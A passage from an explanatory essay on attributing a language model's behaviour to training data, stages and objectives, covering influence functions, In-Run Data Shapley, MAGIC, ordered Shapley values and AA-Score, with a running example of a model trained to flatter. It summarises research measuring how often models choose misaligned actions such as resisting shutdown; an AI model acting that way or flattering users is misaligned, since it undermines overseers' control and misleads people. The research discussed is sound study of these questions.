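$$s_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, s_t + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\delta_t\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta_t)$$

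where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, $b$ is the batch size, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains example $k$ and 0 otherwise. The last term adds the push that the update would lack without the example. The other term carries earlier differences forward, shrinking them in directions where the loss curves upwards and leaving them alone where it is flat.

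These predictions tend to be more accurate than those of influence functions but take more computation. The rule above also has to run separately for each training example or group the analyst wants to remove.

The two methods agree in a simple case. With one parameter, constant curvature $h$ and a constant gradient $g$ for example $k$, the difference settles on average at $g/(nh)$, where the shrinkage balances the new pushes. The influence function predicts the same value.

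*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a much more general version for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method in which each update subtracts the batch's average gradient times the learning rate. As training continues indefinitely, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from a possible leftover in flat directions. The theorem has these conditions:

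- The curvature of the training loss and the gradient of example $k$ are bounded and don't change abruptly.
- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, slowly enough for its sum over all updates to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of its squares to be finite.
- The parameters and the predicted differences stay bounded.
- The run converges to local minima, not to saddle points, where the loss still falls in some direction.
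- At those minima, the gradient of example $k$ has no component in the flat directions, and the curvature in other directions isn't arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, following the gradient reaches a minimum quickly enough.

The main advance on the usual derivation is that the minimum no longer has to be unique. The limit uses a version of $H^{-1}$ that ignores flat directions, because they have no curvature to invert. The remaining term depends on the history of the run and may never converge, but it is exactly zero for generalised linear models, including logistic regression.

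The paper tests the theorem on a small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90%, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. Flat directions hardly affected the measured outputs, so ignoring the leftover did little harm.

This makes influence functions more credible for small models after long training, but gives less support for using them on large language models, which developers usually stop training well before the parameters settle. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds that influence functions ignore the order of the data. That order matters when training happens in stages, so an estimator for whole stages has to account for the order in which they ran.

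### A Shapley value for every update

Shapley values normally require retraining on many subsets. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid this by treating each update as a small game whose players are the examples in the batch. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, has four steps:

1. Before an update, take the model's current loss on some chosen validation text.
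2. For each subset of the batch, consider an update that uses only the gradients from that subset, and find how much it would lower the validation loss.
3. Compute each example's Shapley value from these reductions, giving zero to every example outside the batch.
4. Add up each example's values over all the updates in the run.

The second step would be far too slow if the analyst had to try every subset. But a single update changes the parameters very little, so a Taylor expansion approximates the change in loss well. Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the gradient of the validation loss and $g_z$ the gradient of the loss on training example $z$. The Shapley value of $z$ for one update is then approximately

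$$\phi_z \approx \eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_z \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H_{\text{val}} \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} g_j$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the curvature of the validation loss. A positive value means that the example lowered the loss. The first-order version of the method keeps only the first term, which is large when the training example and the validation text push the parameters in the same direction. The second-order version includes the other term, which accounts for interactions within the batch.

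Suppose a batch contains two identical examples. Either one alone would lower the loss by 8, because the first-order term lowers it by 10 and the curvature term raises it by 2. Using both doubles the update, which doubles the first-order term but quadruples the curvature term, so together they lower the loss by $20 - 8 = 12$. The second-order formula gives each example 6. The first-order formula gives each 10, for a total of 20, which is more than the actual reduction.

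If the two copies fall in successive batches instead, the earlier one gets 8 and the later one 4, provided their own gradients stay the same. The copies are still identical and the total is still 12, so the difference in credit comes only from the order of the data.

#### Which game the axioms apply to

The Shapley axioms hold for the sum of these small games, before the Taylor approximation. In that combined game, a coalition's score is the total loss reduction its members would produce if every update started from the parameters reached by training on the full dataset. Measuring this directly would mean that, at each step, one would update the model on only the coalition's examples, record the change in loss, and then reset the model to its actual next checkpoint. Training on the coalition alone involves no such resets. Wang and colleagues' description of the combined score as the loss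 change if only a subset of the data were used is therefore misleading, because the missing examples still affect the starting point of every later update.

Suppose that the flattering model is trained on A, B and C in that order, that the rest of its training doesn't affect flattery, and that its score after each stage matches the invented table. The score then rises from 0 to 30 with A, stays at 30 with B, and rises to 60 with C.

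| Component | In-run value, order A, B, C | Shapley value from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A (web documents) | 30 | 20 |
| B (demonstrations) | 0 | 20 |
| C (preference stage) | 30 | 20 |

The in-run values are the credits for the actual training order alone, and B gets no credit only because A came first. Symmetry still holds, because A and B are not interchangeable in a game that starts from the actual run.

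The values are deterministic for a given run, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage, but a second run with a new seed would produce its own values. Because the method doesn't measure seed noise, a developer can't use it to estimate how much the next run might differ. Wang and colleagues accept that retraining-based values are preferable for understanding the learning process in general.

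#### Cost and findings

Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the ghost dot-product. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal that comes back through it. The dot product of two such gradients equals the product of two much smaller dot products, one between the inputs and one between the error signals. Ordinary training already computes these vectors, so with the validation text added to the batch, one backward pass gives every first-order value.

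In tests on a single A100, training with the first-order method took barely longer than normal training, and the second-order method took about twice as long. On GPT-2, the first-order approximation had a rank correlation above 0.94 with the actual changes in loss.

The analyst must choose the validation text before training starts, or save checkpoints and approximate the values later. The score must also have a gradient, so it can't be the percentage of replies that are flattering. The makers of the flattering model could instead use the probability it assigns to a fixed set of flattering replies. An outside auditor with only the finished model could not compute these values.

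Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia-410M using the Pile, a large text collection that its creators had already filtered for quality. About 16% of the data had negative values, and much of that portion was noisy. GPT-2 retrained without the negative-valued passages reached a fixed test loss in about 25% fewer updates. This is good evidence that the passages were harmful as a group, but it doesn't show that each passage's value was accurate.

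They also tracked which sources helped the model predict a piece of mathematical text. Papers from ArXiv, a repository with many mathematics and physics papers, contributed most. General web pages helped for the first few updates, then had negative values, and ended up contributing almost nothing. Average values for all sources shrank towards zero as training went on, so a supplier whose passages came late would earn less than one whose similar passages came near the start.

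In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new texts with varying degrees of similarity to passages from the training data. When a new text shared only a broad topic with the original passage, the original ranked about 142nd on average out of some 320,000 by second-order value. A method that compares word frequencies ranked it around 20,900th. Wang and colleagues argue that the owners of such passages deserve a share of royalties even if the model never copies them. The ranking supports the view that the passages are relevant, but it covers only three source passages and does not show how large a share would be.

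The formula also assumes SGD, whereas Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a version of the widely used Adam optimiser. Adam uses a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's update by a measure of its recent gradient sizes, so an update isn't just the sum of separate contributions from the examples in the batch. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between SGD-based values and the true contributions under Adam, but about 0.74 in a test of SGD-based values against actual changes in loss. The paper's own formula, which treats Adam's running averages as fixed during each update, achieved a correlation above 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed.

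Ding and colleagues also estimated ordinary Data Shapley values by retraining with each optimiser and found a correlation of 0.06 between the two sets of values. They conclude that the value of data depends on the optimiser. This is likely, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because Wang and Jia found a rank correlation of only 0.04 between seeds using the same optimiser.

### Predicting a retrained run with MAGIC

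In-Run Data Shapley divides up the changes in loss that happened during a run. MAGIC predicts what would have happened to that run with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that the final output depends only on the data weights. A weight of 1 means normal training on an example, and a weight of 0 removes it. If $f(\mathbf{w})$ is the output for a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, the prediction is

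$$\hat f(\mathbf{w}) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1}) \cdot (\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the list with every weight equal to 1. The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{1})$ is the exact influence function for this run, with no assumption that training reached a minimum.

The computation starts from the final output and works back through the recorded training run, finding at each update how the data weights affected the output through that step. The direction affects how much computation is needed, because a backward pass gives the effects of all the training examples on one output, while the forward rule for unrolled differentiation follows one training example and gives its effect on any output. An algorithm called REPLAY reconstructs the intermediate states during the backward pass, so it stores only a few of them.

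Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by removing random subsets of the data and retraining with the same random choices. With 1% of the data removed, the average linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the correct size, while the other methods' predictions needed rescaling.

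Part of the gap may come from the test. TRAK, one of the other methods, averages over several models, so it could predict the average effect well and still do badly on one fixed run. MAGIC's scores still show that the effect of a small change to the data on one neural network is almost exactly predictable.

For a single output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. Ilyas and Engstrom count each test example as a separate output, so explaining 1,000 of them would take as much computation as training the model thousands of times. But a behaviour score averaged over a test set is a single output, so it needs only one calculation, provided that it has a gradient.

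MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in $\nabla f$. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred updates and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those updates. An auditor with full access to the data and training code might therefore still be unable to apply MAGIC to a deployed model because of the recipe used to train it.

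### Small changes and whole components

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed. Its LDS was near 1 with 1% of the data removed but noticeably lower with 20% removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, because MAGIC's prediction is linear and the true response is not. Even an exact derivative describes only small changes around the full dataset.

Consider again the flattering model without B. Suppose that the makers can give all of A's documents a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and that on the deployed model's seed the score is

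$$F(w) = \frac{66\,w}{w + 0.1}$$

A small amount of gushing text teaches most of the habit, and the rest adds little. The slope at $w = 1$ is about 5.5 points per unit of weight, which gives these predictions:

| Reduction in A's weight | Predicted drop in flattery (points) | Actual drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 16 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 60 |

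The prediction is excellent for a 1% reduction and reasonable for 10%. For complete removal, it misses more than 90% of the effect.

A derivative can also overstate the effect of removing A. If reducing A's weight by 10% lowered the score steadily from 60 to 50 and any further reduction changed nothing, the slope would predict a drop of 100 points from removing A, more than the model's entire score.

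A sensitivity of 5.5 points is therefore not an estimate of the share of flattery due to A, even if sensitivity counts as causation. The makers can infer from it that trimming A slightly will hardly reduce flattery. The distinction matters less for single examples among millions, because removing one is already a small change. But removing a large component, such as a data source, can take the model far outside the range where the straight line holds.

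For large components, developers can measure the effect on one model directly by retraining it with the same random choices and zero weight on the component's data. This takes one extra training run per component. One MAGIC calculation covers all the components but takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so with only a few components, retraining takes about the same compute or less.

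## Training stages and objectives

Removing a few documents changes little in the rest of the flattering model's training, but removing a whole stage changes more, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Some combinations of stages also produce a model that nobody could sensibly score.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how the stages after pretraining shape the opinions that models express. The models answered survey questions by giving the number of an option. Before supervised fine-tuning, the three pretrained models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, because they had not learned the answer format. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore did not score these models and began every pipeline with supervised fine-tuning. An ordinary Shapley calculation would need a score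 for the pretrained models and another for preference optimisation without fine-tuning, and it isn't clear that the second score would mean anything.

### Shares when the order is restricted

Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, adapted the Shapley value to games in which some players can join only after others. Their rule averages marginal contributions only over the orders that respect the constraints. In a game with three players, A, B and C, if C must come after A and B, two of the six orders remain. If A must also come before B, as pretraining comes before training on demonstrations, only one remains.

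| Orders allowed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C after A and B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A, then B, then C | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Every row adds up to 60, and no score in the value function has changed.

*Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) lists the four axioms that uniquely determine this rule. Efficiency and linearity are the same as before, and the third axiom gives nothing to a component that never changes the score. The fourth, hierarchical strength, replaces symmetry. It divides any interaction among a group's members in proportion to their strengths. A component's strength within a group is the proportion of allowed orders in which it comes last among the group's members.

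When C always comes last, it gets the whole of every interaction that involves it: 30 points with A, 30 with B and −30 for all three together, for a total of 30. A and B split their redundancy of −30 equally, so each keeps 15 of the 30 points it scores alone. If B also always comes after A, B takes the whole −30 and gets 0 points.

So the later component gets the credit for amplification and bears the cost of redundancy.

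Restricting the order also reduces the number of scores needed. If C is always last, it never appears alone, with only A, or with only B, so five of the eight rows are enough. A pipeline of ten stages in a fixed order needs 11 scores instead of 1,024. The restriction also removes much of the arbitrariness that Diehl and Wilson complained of, since nobody has to decide how to score a pipeline that could not exist.

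A component's fixed-order share can differ from the effect of deleting it, though the two are easy to confuse. They are equal for the last stage, C, whose removal lowers the score by 30. A's share is also 30, but removing A does not change the score.

### Choosing which orders count

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow any set of probabilities over the orders. If $w(\pi)$ is the probability of order $\pi$, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in that order, then

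$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

Equal probabilities give the ordinary Shapley value. Unequal probabilities violate the symmetry axiom but satisfy the others, so the shares still add up to the total.

Frye and colleagues designed asymmetric Shapley values to explain predictions from a model's inputs, using any known causal relationships among those inputs. In one experiment, a neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers placed age, sex, native country and race before features that these could influence, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features.

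Shapley values can take account of a known causal order in two ways. The distal approach adds causes before their effects, which favours root causes. The proximate approach reverses the order, which favours immediate causes. For components trained in the order A, B, C, the distal approach gives A, B and C shares of 30, 0 and 30. The proximate approach adds them in the order C, B, A and gives A, B and C shares of 0, 60 and 0.

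B's share therefore goes from none of the credit to all of it, although the pipeline has not changed. To settle the shares, the analyst must know the training order and also decide whether to credit a stage for what it adds to the earlier stages or for what the later ones would lack without it.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, argue for following the documented order when a company pays the suppliers of a model. They identify three ways in which one contribution can depend on another:

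- Derived data, such as paraphrases or synthetic examples, depend on their source.
- A service, such as removing duplicates or checking labels, depends on the data it works on.
- Data for a late stage depend on the model that enters that stage.

Zheng and colleagues' method, Asymmetric Data Shapley, sorts contributions into ordered groups. It credits each group with exactly what it adds to the groups before it, then divides that credit among the group's members by the ordinary Shapley rule. An earlier paper, *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, gave zero weight to orders that break the required sequence. Zheng and colleagues report that ignoring these dependencies shifts value from useful upstream data and services towards redundant derived data.

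The case for an order is strongest when one component could not exist without another. If B consisted of machine-written paraphrases of A, someone could train on B alone but could not have created B without A. Giving A 30 points and B none then seems more reasonable than giving them 20 each.

The case is weaker if A comes first only because pretraining does. The demonstrations would have taught the habit without A, yet their suppliers lose their whole share because of a scheduling decision. Developers who can choose the order can therefore influence who gets paid. Zheng and colleagues extend their framework to cases where the evidence supports several possible structures, which at least shows how much the shares depend on the structure chosen.

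### When the training order changes the model

So far, each coalition has had a single score, and the order has affected only how the analyst assigns credit. If developers might run the stages in a different order, the value function must also depend on that order.

*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* covers games in which a coalition's value depends on both its members and their order. Counting order, three components have 16 possible coalitions instead of eight, and five have 326 instead of 32. Nowak and Radzik extended the Shapley value to such games in 1994. They measure a player's marginal contribution by placing that player last in the sequence, as *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains.

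Suppose the flattering model is trained without A, and training on B and then C gives a score of 60. If C comes first, the demonstrations in B overwrite part of what the model learned from C, and the score is 40.

| Training order | Final score | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C, then B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The shares now add up to 50, the average of the two pipelines' scores. A developer who has already trained the model in the order B, C has 60 points to explain, so the average over training orders applies to pipelines in general rather than to that particular model. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* combines the two ideas, for games where order affects the score and only some orders are possible.

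### Swapping DPO and GRPO

Liu and colleagues tested whether the order of real training stages matters. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets in which the proportion of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

One study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to give a chosen answer a higher probability than a rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. The five training paths were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both methods in either order.

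The behaviour score was the proportion of answers that matched the first group's majority, ignoring answers that matched neither:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers that match each group. If 70% of the training answers come from Democrats and the model's agreement with Democrats is above 0.7, the training has amplified the imbalance.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered in different words. SFT, then DPO, then GRPO amplified it least, while SFT, then GRPO, then DPO amplified it much more. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model confident, so the answers it later samples during GRPO seldom differ and give it little to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on sampled answers in this way, so it can still have a large effect after GRPO.

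The paper concludes that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, but its design changed more than the order. Every stage except the last used a balanced training set, so swapping the methods also changed which one was trained on the unbalanced data. The two paths that ended in GRPO had the weakest amplification, whether or not DPO came before it, and both paths that ended in DPO had stronger amplification. Much of the difference may therefore come from which method was trained on the unbalanced data. Running both orders with the same unbalanced set at every stage would separate the two explanations.

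### Preferences that later stages don't remove

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a model a political preference and then tried to remove it with further training. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, which produced Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then varied the mixture in the final stage of each training path.

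A second round of SFT could return any of the 11 copies to equal agreement, with a final mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO preserved more of the starting preference. With a balanced final set, the copies stayed close to their starting preferences, and returning an extreme copy to equal agreement required a clear majority of answers from the other side. For some starting copies, no mixture could restore equal agreement on the paths that included GRPO.

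The starting preference had the most influence on the SFT, DPO, GRPO path. But all stages before the last used the starting mixture, so the three-stage paths trained on the unwanted preference twice. This repetition could explain part of the preference's persistence, regardless of the training methods.

An early stage's share depends on the training method that follows it as well as on its own data. If the last stage is a second SFT, its data largely determine the final score, and the first stage may have a leave-one-out effect close to zero. The first stage still matters if the last stage is instead DPO on the same data.

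A final score can also hide differences between training histories. Liu and colleagues took models that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training and tried to reverse that preference by scaling down the last stage's change to the weights. This flipped 59% of the answers in models whose first stage had taught Republican answers, but only 1% in models that had learned Democratic answers in both stages. An analyst who scored only the final answers could give the first stage no credit in both cases, although it affected how easy the second stage was to undo.

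### The same documents at different times

Developers can also move data from one stage to another. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as resisting shutdown.

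Without the synthetic documents, the pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about good behaviour, spread throughout pretraining, lowered this to 9%, while documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%.

The researchers also tried adding the documents later. One version used about 500 million tokens (words or word-pieces) of them during midtraining, the last 9% of the model's initial training. Another used the same mixture in a short extra training period after midtraining. Before any post-training, the later the documents were added, the more they raised or lowered the misalignment rate.

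This is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't isolate timing. The late synthetic documents had a larger effect, even though the version that used them throughout had about ten times as many. The two late versions used the same amount, but synthetic documents made up about 1% of the midtraining data and half of the data in the extra period. In the extra period, the model also saw them immediately before the test, which could make their effect look larger than it would be after further training.

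After SFT and DPO, the advantage of late documents was much less clear. The model that had seen good behaviour throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one that saw it only in the extra period. Tice and colleagues lacked the compute to repeat runs with other seeds, since each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their error bars cover variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs, so the two-point gap could easily be chance.

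The documents about bad behaviour raised the pretrained model's misalignment rate by six points, but after the same post-training, that model was less misaligned than the one trained without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When they inserted such documents late, the increase survived post-training.

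Their results allow a Shapley calculation with two real components. The first is the documents about good behaviour spread throughout pretraining. The second is post-training together with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asks for helpful, honest and harmless replies.

| Components included | Misaligned choices (%) |
|---|---|
| neither | 45 |
| documents | 9 |
| post-training and prompt | 34 |
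| both | 9 |

The total change is −36 points, and the methods divide it as follows:

| Method | Documents | Post-training and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −25 | 0 |
| Shapley | −30.5 | −5.5 |
| Actual training order | −36 | 0 |

Post-training lowers the rate by 11 points when the documents are absent and has no effect when they are present. It therefore gets no credit when the stages are added in their actual order. All four scores come from single training runs, and the post-training data focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so the table provides little evidence about post-training aimed at the tested behaviours.

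### Changing the order within pretraining

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) used much smaller models, which allowed them to train many seeds. In one experiment, a two-layer network received examples of a hidden rule, which was to copy either the first or the last symbol in a string. It then had to apply that rule to a new string.

One training schedule used equal numbers of both kinds of example throughout, while the other began with 90% of one kind and moved gradually to an equal mix. With the changing schedule, all 100 seeds learned to apply both rules to new examples. Only 22 of 100 did so with the constant schedule, and the rest seemed to memorise their training examples.

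The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. Networks from the constant schedule began to refuse the other task as well, especially early in fine-tuning, while those from the changing schedule mostly refused only the intended one. By disabling parts of the networks, the researchers found that the constant schedule had produced a shared internal pathway for both tasks, while the changing schedule had produced more separate pathways.

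These schedules also differ in their total mix of data. A steady move from 90% to 50% averages 70%, so the changing schedule contained more examples of one task. A second experiment comes closer to changing only the timing. Bruijns and colleagues built an artificial language of short biographies with rules such as "anyone called Bob must be a builder". In one schedule, 40% of the sentences broke the rules throughout training. In the other, the proportion rose steadily from 5% to 80%, which gives about the same total.

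After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, networks of each kind, with 20 seeds per kind, almost never broke the rules when they wrote freely. But when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the networks trained on the changing schedule gave wrong completions less probability than the others did. The schedule would therefore get almost no credit if the behaviour score were based on free writing, but some if it were based on targeted prompts.

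This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where late documents about bad behaviour had a more lasting effect than early ones. The difference may arise because fine-tuning in the artificial language taught exactly the rules that the late sentences had broken, whereas the post-training that Tice and colleagues used did not target the behaviours they tested. It may also matter that one study used tiny networks and the other large language models. Neither study supports a general rule that early or late data matter more.

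If timing matters this much, a component has to be defined by both its documents and when they are used in training. The makers of the flattering model would have to specify that point for A. The same documents at a later stage would be a different component with its own value.

### Estimating the effect of skipping a stage

The most direct way to measure a stage's effect is to retrain without it, but removing an early stage means repeating everything that followed. Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect as the result of skipping its updates. Their Accountability Attribution Score (AA-Score) estimates this effect without retraining.

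The method is similar to unrolled differentiation, but it follows the effect of a skipped update instead of a missing training example. It also tracks momentum, a running total of past gradients that affects each new update. It has four steps:

1. For each update in the stage, record how it changed the model's parameters and the momentum.
2. Estimate how this change would grow, shrink or turn during every later update.
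3. Multiply the resulting change in the final parameters by the rate at which the behaviour score changes with each parameter.
4. Add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

If $d_k$ is the estimated difference after $k$ updates, with the parameters listed above the momentum, the second step uses the rule

$$d_{k+1} = \begin{pmatrix} I - \eta_k(H_k + \lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I \\ H_k + \lambda I & \mu I \end{pmatrix} d_k$$

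As in unrolled differentiation, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $H_k$ is the curvature. The new symbol $\mu$ sets how much momentum carries over, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

In the simplest case, with one parameter and no momentum or weight decay, each later update multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, about 37% of the difference remains after 100 updates and almost none after 1,000. If the curvature is negative and $\eta h$ is −0.01, the difference grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 updates. Later training can therefore erase or magnify an early stage's effect, and small errors in the estimate grow in the same way.

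Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error under some smoothness and stability assumptions:

$$|\tau - \hat\tau| \le \frac{L_\gamma D^2}{2}\, e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-t)}$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect and $\hat\tau$ the estimate. $D$ measures how much the stage's updates changed the parameters and momentum, $K-t$ is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, and $\eta$ is now the largest learning rate. $\Lambda$ measures instability, and $L_\gamma$ depends on how sharply the loss and the behaviour score curve.

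Doubling $D$ quadruples the limit on the error, and the limit grows exponentially with the number of later updates. If $2\eta\Lambda$ were 0.001, 1,000 further updates would multiply the limit by about 2.7, and 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the limit is highest for pretraining, which comes first and moves the parameters furthest.

The researchers tested the estimates by training models in three stages, each on different data, and then retraining them, skipping one stage at a time. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual effects across test examples.

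| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In eight of these nine cases, the AA-Score did better than a method for single training examples that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to stages. On CelebA, the score was more accurate for later stages, as the error limit would suggest. On the X-rays, the last stage had the lowest correlation, so accuracy depends on more than the time since a stage.

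The correlations show how well the method predicts which test examples a stage affects most. As with datamodels, they don't show that it predicts the size of the effect correctly, and an analyst needs that size to say how many of the 60 points come from a stage.

Skipping the last stage's updates leaves the model as it was before that stage began, so a developer who saved that checkpoint can score it directly and needs no estimate. Estimates are more useful for middle stages, where the alternative is to rerun every later stage.

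Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to decide which parts of training to remove. They trained models to recognise blonde hair in photographs and toxicity in comments. In the data, hair colour was correlated with gender, and toxicity with mentions of groups such as races and religions. They divided training into ten stages and estimated how much each one taught the model to predict the irrelevant feature. On both datasets, skipping the stages with the highest scores weakened this tendency, and skipping those with negative scores strengthened it. They confirmed these effects by retraining, which is better evidence than the scores alone.

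A method that adds up the effects of single updates can't represent substitutes, because its estimate for skipping two stages is always the sum of their separate estimates. Even if it correctly estimated that skipping A alone or B alone has no effect, it would predict that skipping both has no effect.

The method also needs the recorded training path and can take a lot of computation for large models. Zhang and colleagues derived it for SGD with momentum. It is not yet known whether it can work at the scale of the largest models.

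"Skip this stage" doesn't specify what happens to the learning-rate schedule or the momentum. In the retraining tests, the learning rate kept to its planned schedule when a few updates were skipped. When a whole stage was skipped, the schedule and momentum were restarted at the beginning of each later stage. Either choice is reasonable, but they define different counterfactuals and could give different effects.

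### Removing an objective

An objective is harder to remove than data, because a training stage can't run without one. If a stage has a single loss, developers can replace it with another or skip the stage. Blank and colleagues replaced OLMo 3's preference objective with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the effect they measured was relative to supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose that the makers of the flattering model do the same with C. Without C's data, the score is 30. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies raises it to 42, and using the preference objective instead raises it to 60. If the makers credit the data first, the data get 12 points and the objective gets 18. An ordinary Shapley calculation would also consider the objective without any data, which leaves the score at 30, and would give 21 points to the data and 9 to the objective. Crediting the data first seems more sensible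 here, since an objective with no data does nothing. But the 12 and 18 still depend on choosing supervised fine-tuning as the alternative to the preference objective.

Many stages combine several terms in one loss, and deleting one of them also changes the size of the updates. If two terms have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, deleting one makes each SGD update about 29% shorter, as if the developers had also lowered the learning rate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the estimated effects of later updates fell when they cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through training, although the type of data had not changed.

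The same ablation can give an objective a different share of the model's behaviour under Adam than under SGD, because Adam scales each parameter's update by its recent gradients. Suppose one term pushes a parameter up with a strength of 3 and a penalty pushes it down with a strength of 1. Deleting the penalty makes the steps 50% longer under SGD but leaves them about the same length under Adam. With Adam, the penalty may therefore appear to have no effect until the point in training when it would have become strong enough to stop the parameter from rising.

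Rewards in reinforcement learning have a similar problem. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of replies from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model samples four replies, and that the reward is one point for accuracy plus one point for user approval:

| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Training signal, both rewards | Training signal, accuracy only |
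|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

With both rewards, a point for accuracy changes the signal by 1.41. Without the approval reward, it changes the signal by 2, because the rewards are less spread out. Removing the approval reward therefore also strengthens the accuracy reward, and the ablation measures both changes together. Adding an approval reward weakens the accuracy reward. OpenAI thought a new reward had weakened an older one in GPT-4o, and this is one way that could happen, though the company didn't describe this mechanism.

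Developers can deal with the change of scale in several ways, each with its own meaning:

- Deleting the term and changing nothing else measures the effect of that exact edit to the recipe.
- Rescaling the remaining terms, so that the updates keep their original size, comes closer to measuring the term's direction alone.
- Tuning the learning rate again measures the effect of removing the term and then making the best of what remains.
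- Replacing a reward with random numbers of the same spread keeps the division by the standard deviation similar, but adds noise.

A report on an objective's effect should state which of these methods the developers used. Tuning requires the most compute. For a loss with four terms, testing the full loss and the four versions with one term removed, at three learning rates and with three seeds per rate, would take 45 runs.

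Published experiments on training stages and objectives use fewer seeds for larger models. Bruijns and colleagues trained up to 100 seeds of a tiny network. Liu and colleagues, who compared three objectives on the same opinion data, repeated their five training paths with two additional seeds. Tice and colleagues, whose experiments are the closest to a full language-model pipeline, used one seed for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, so they could not directly measure how much a stage's effect varies between runs.

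## Whether the shares identify causes

More seeds would make a share more precise without settling whether it measures a cause. There is a short argument that it does:

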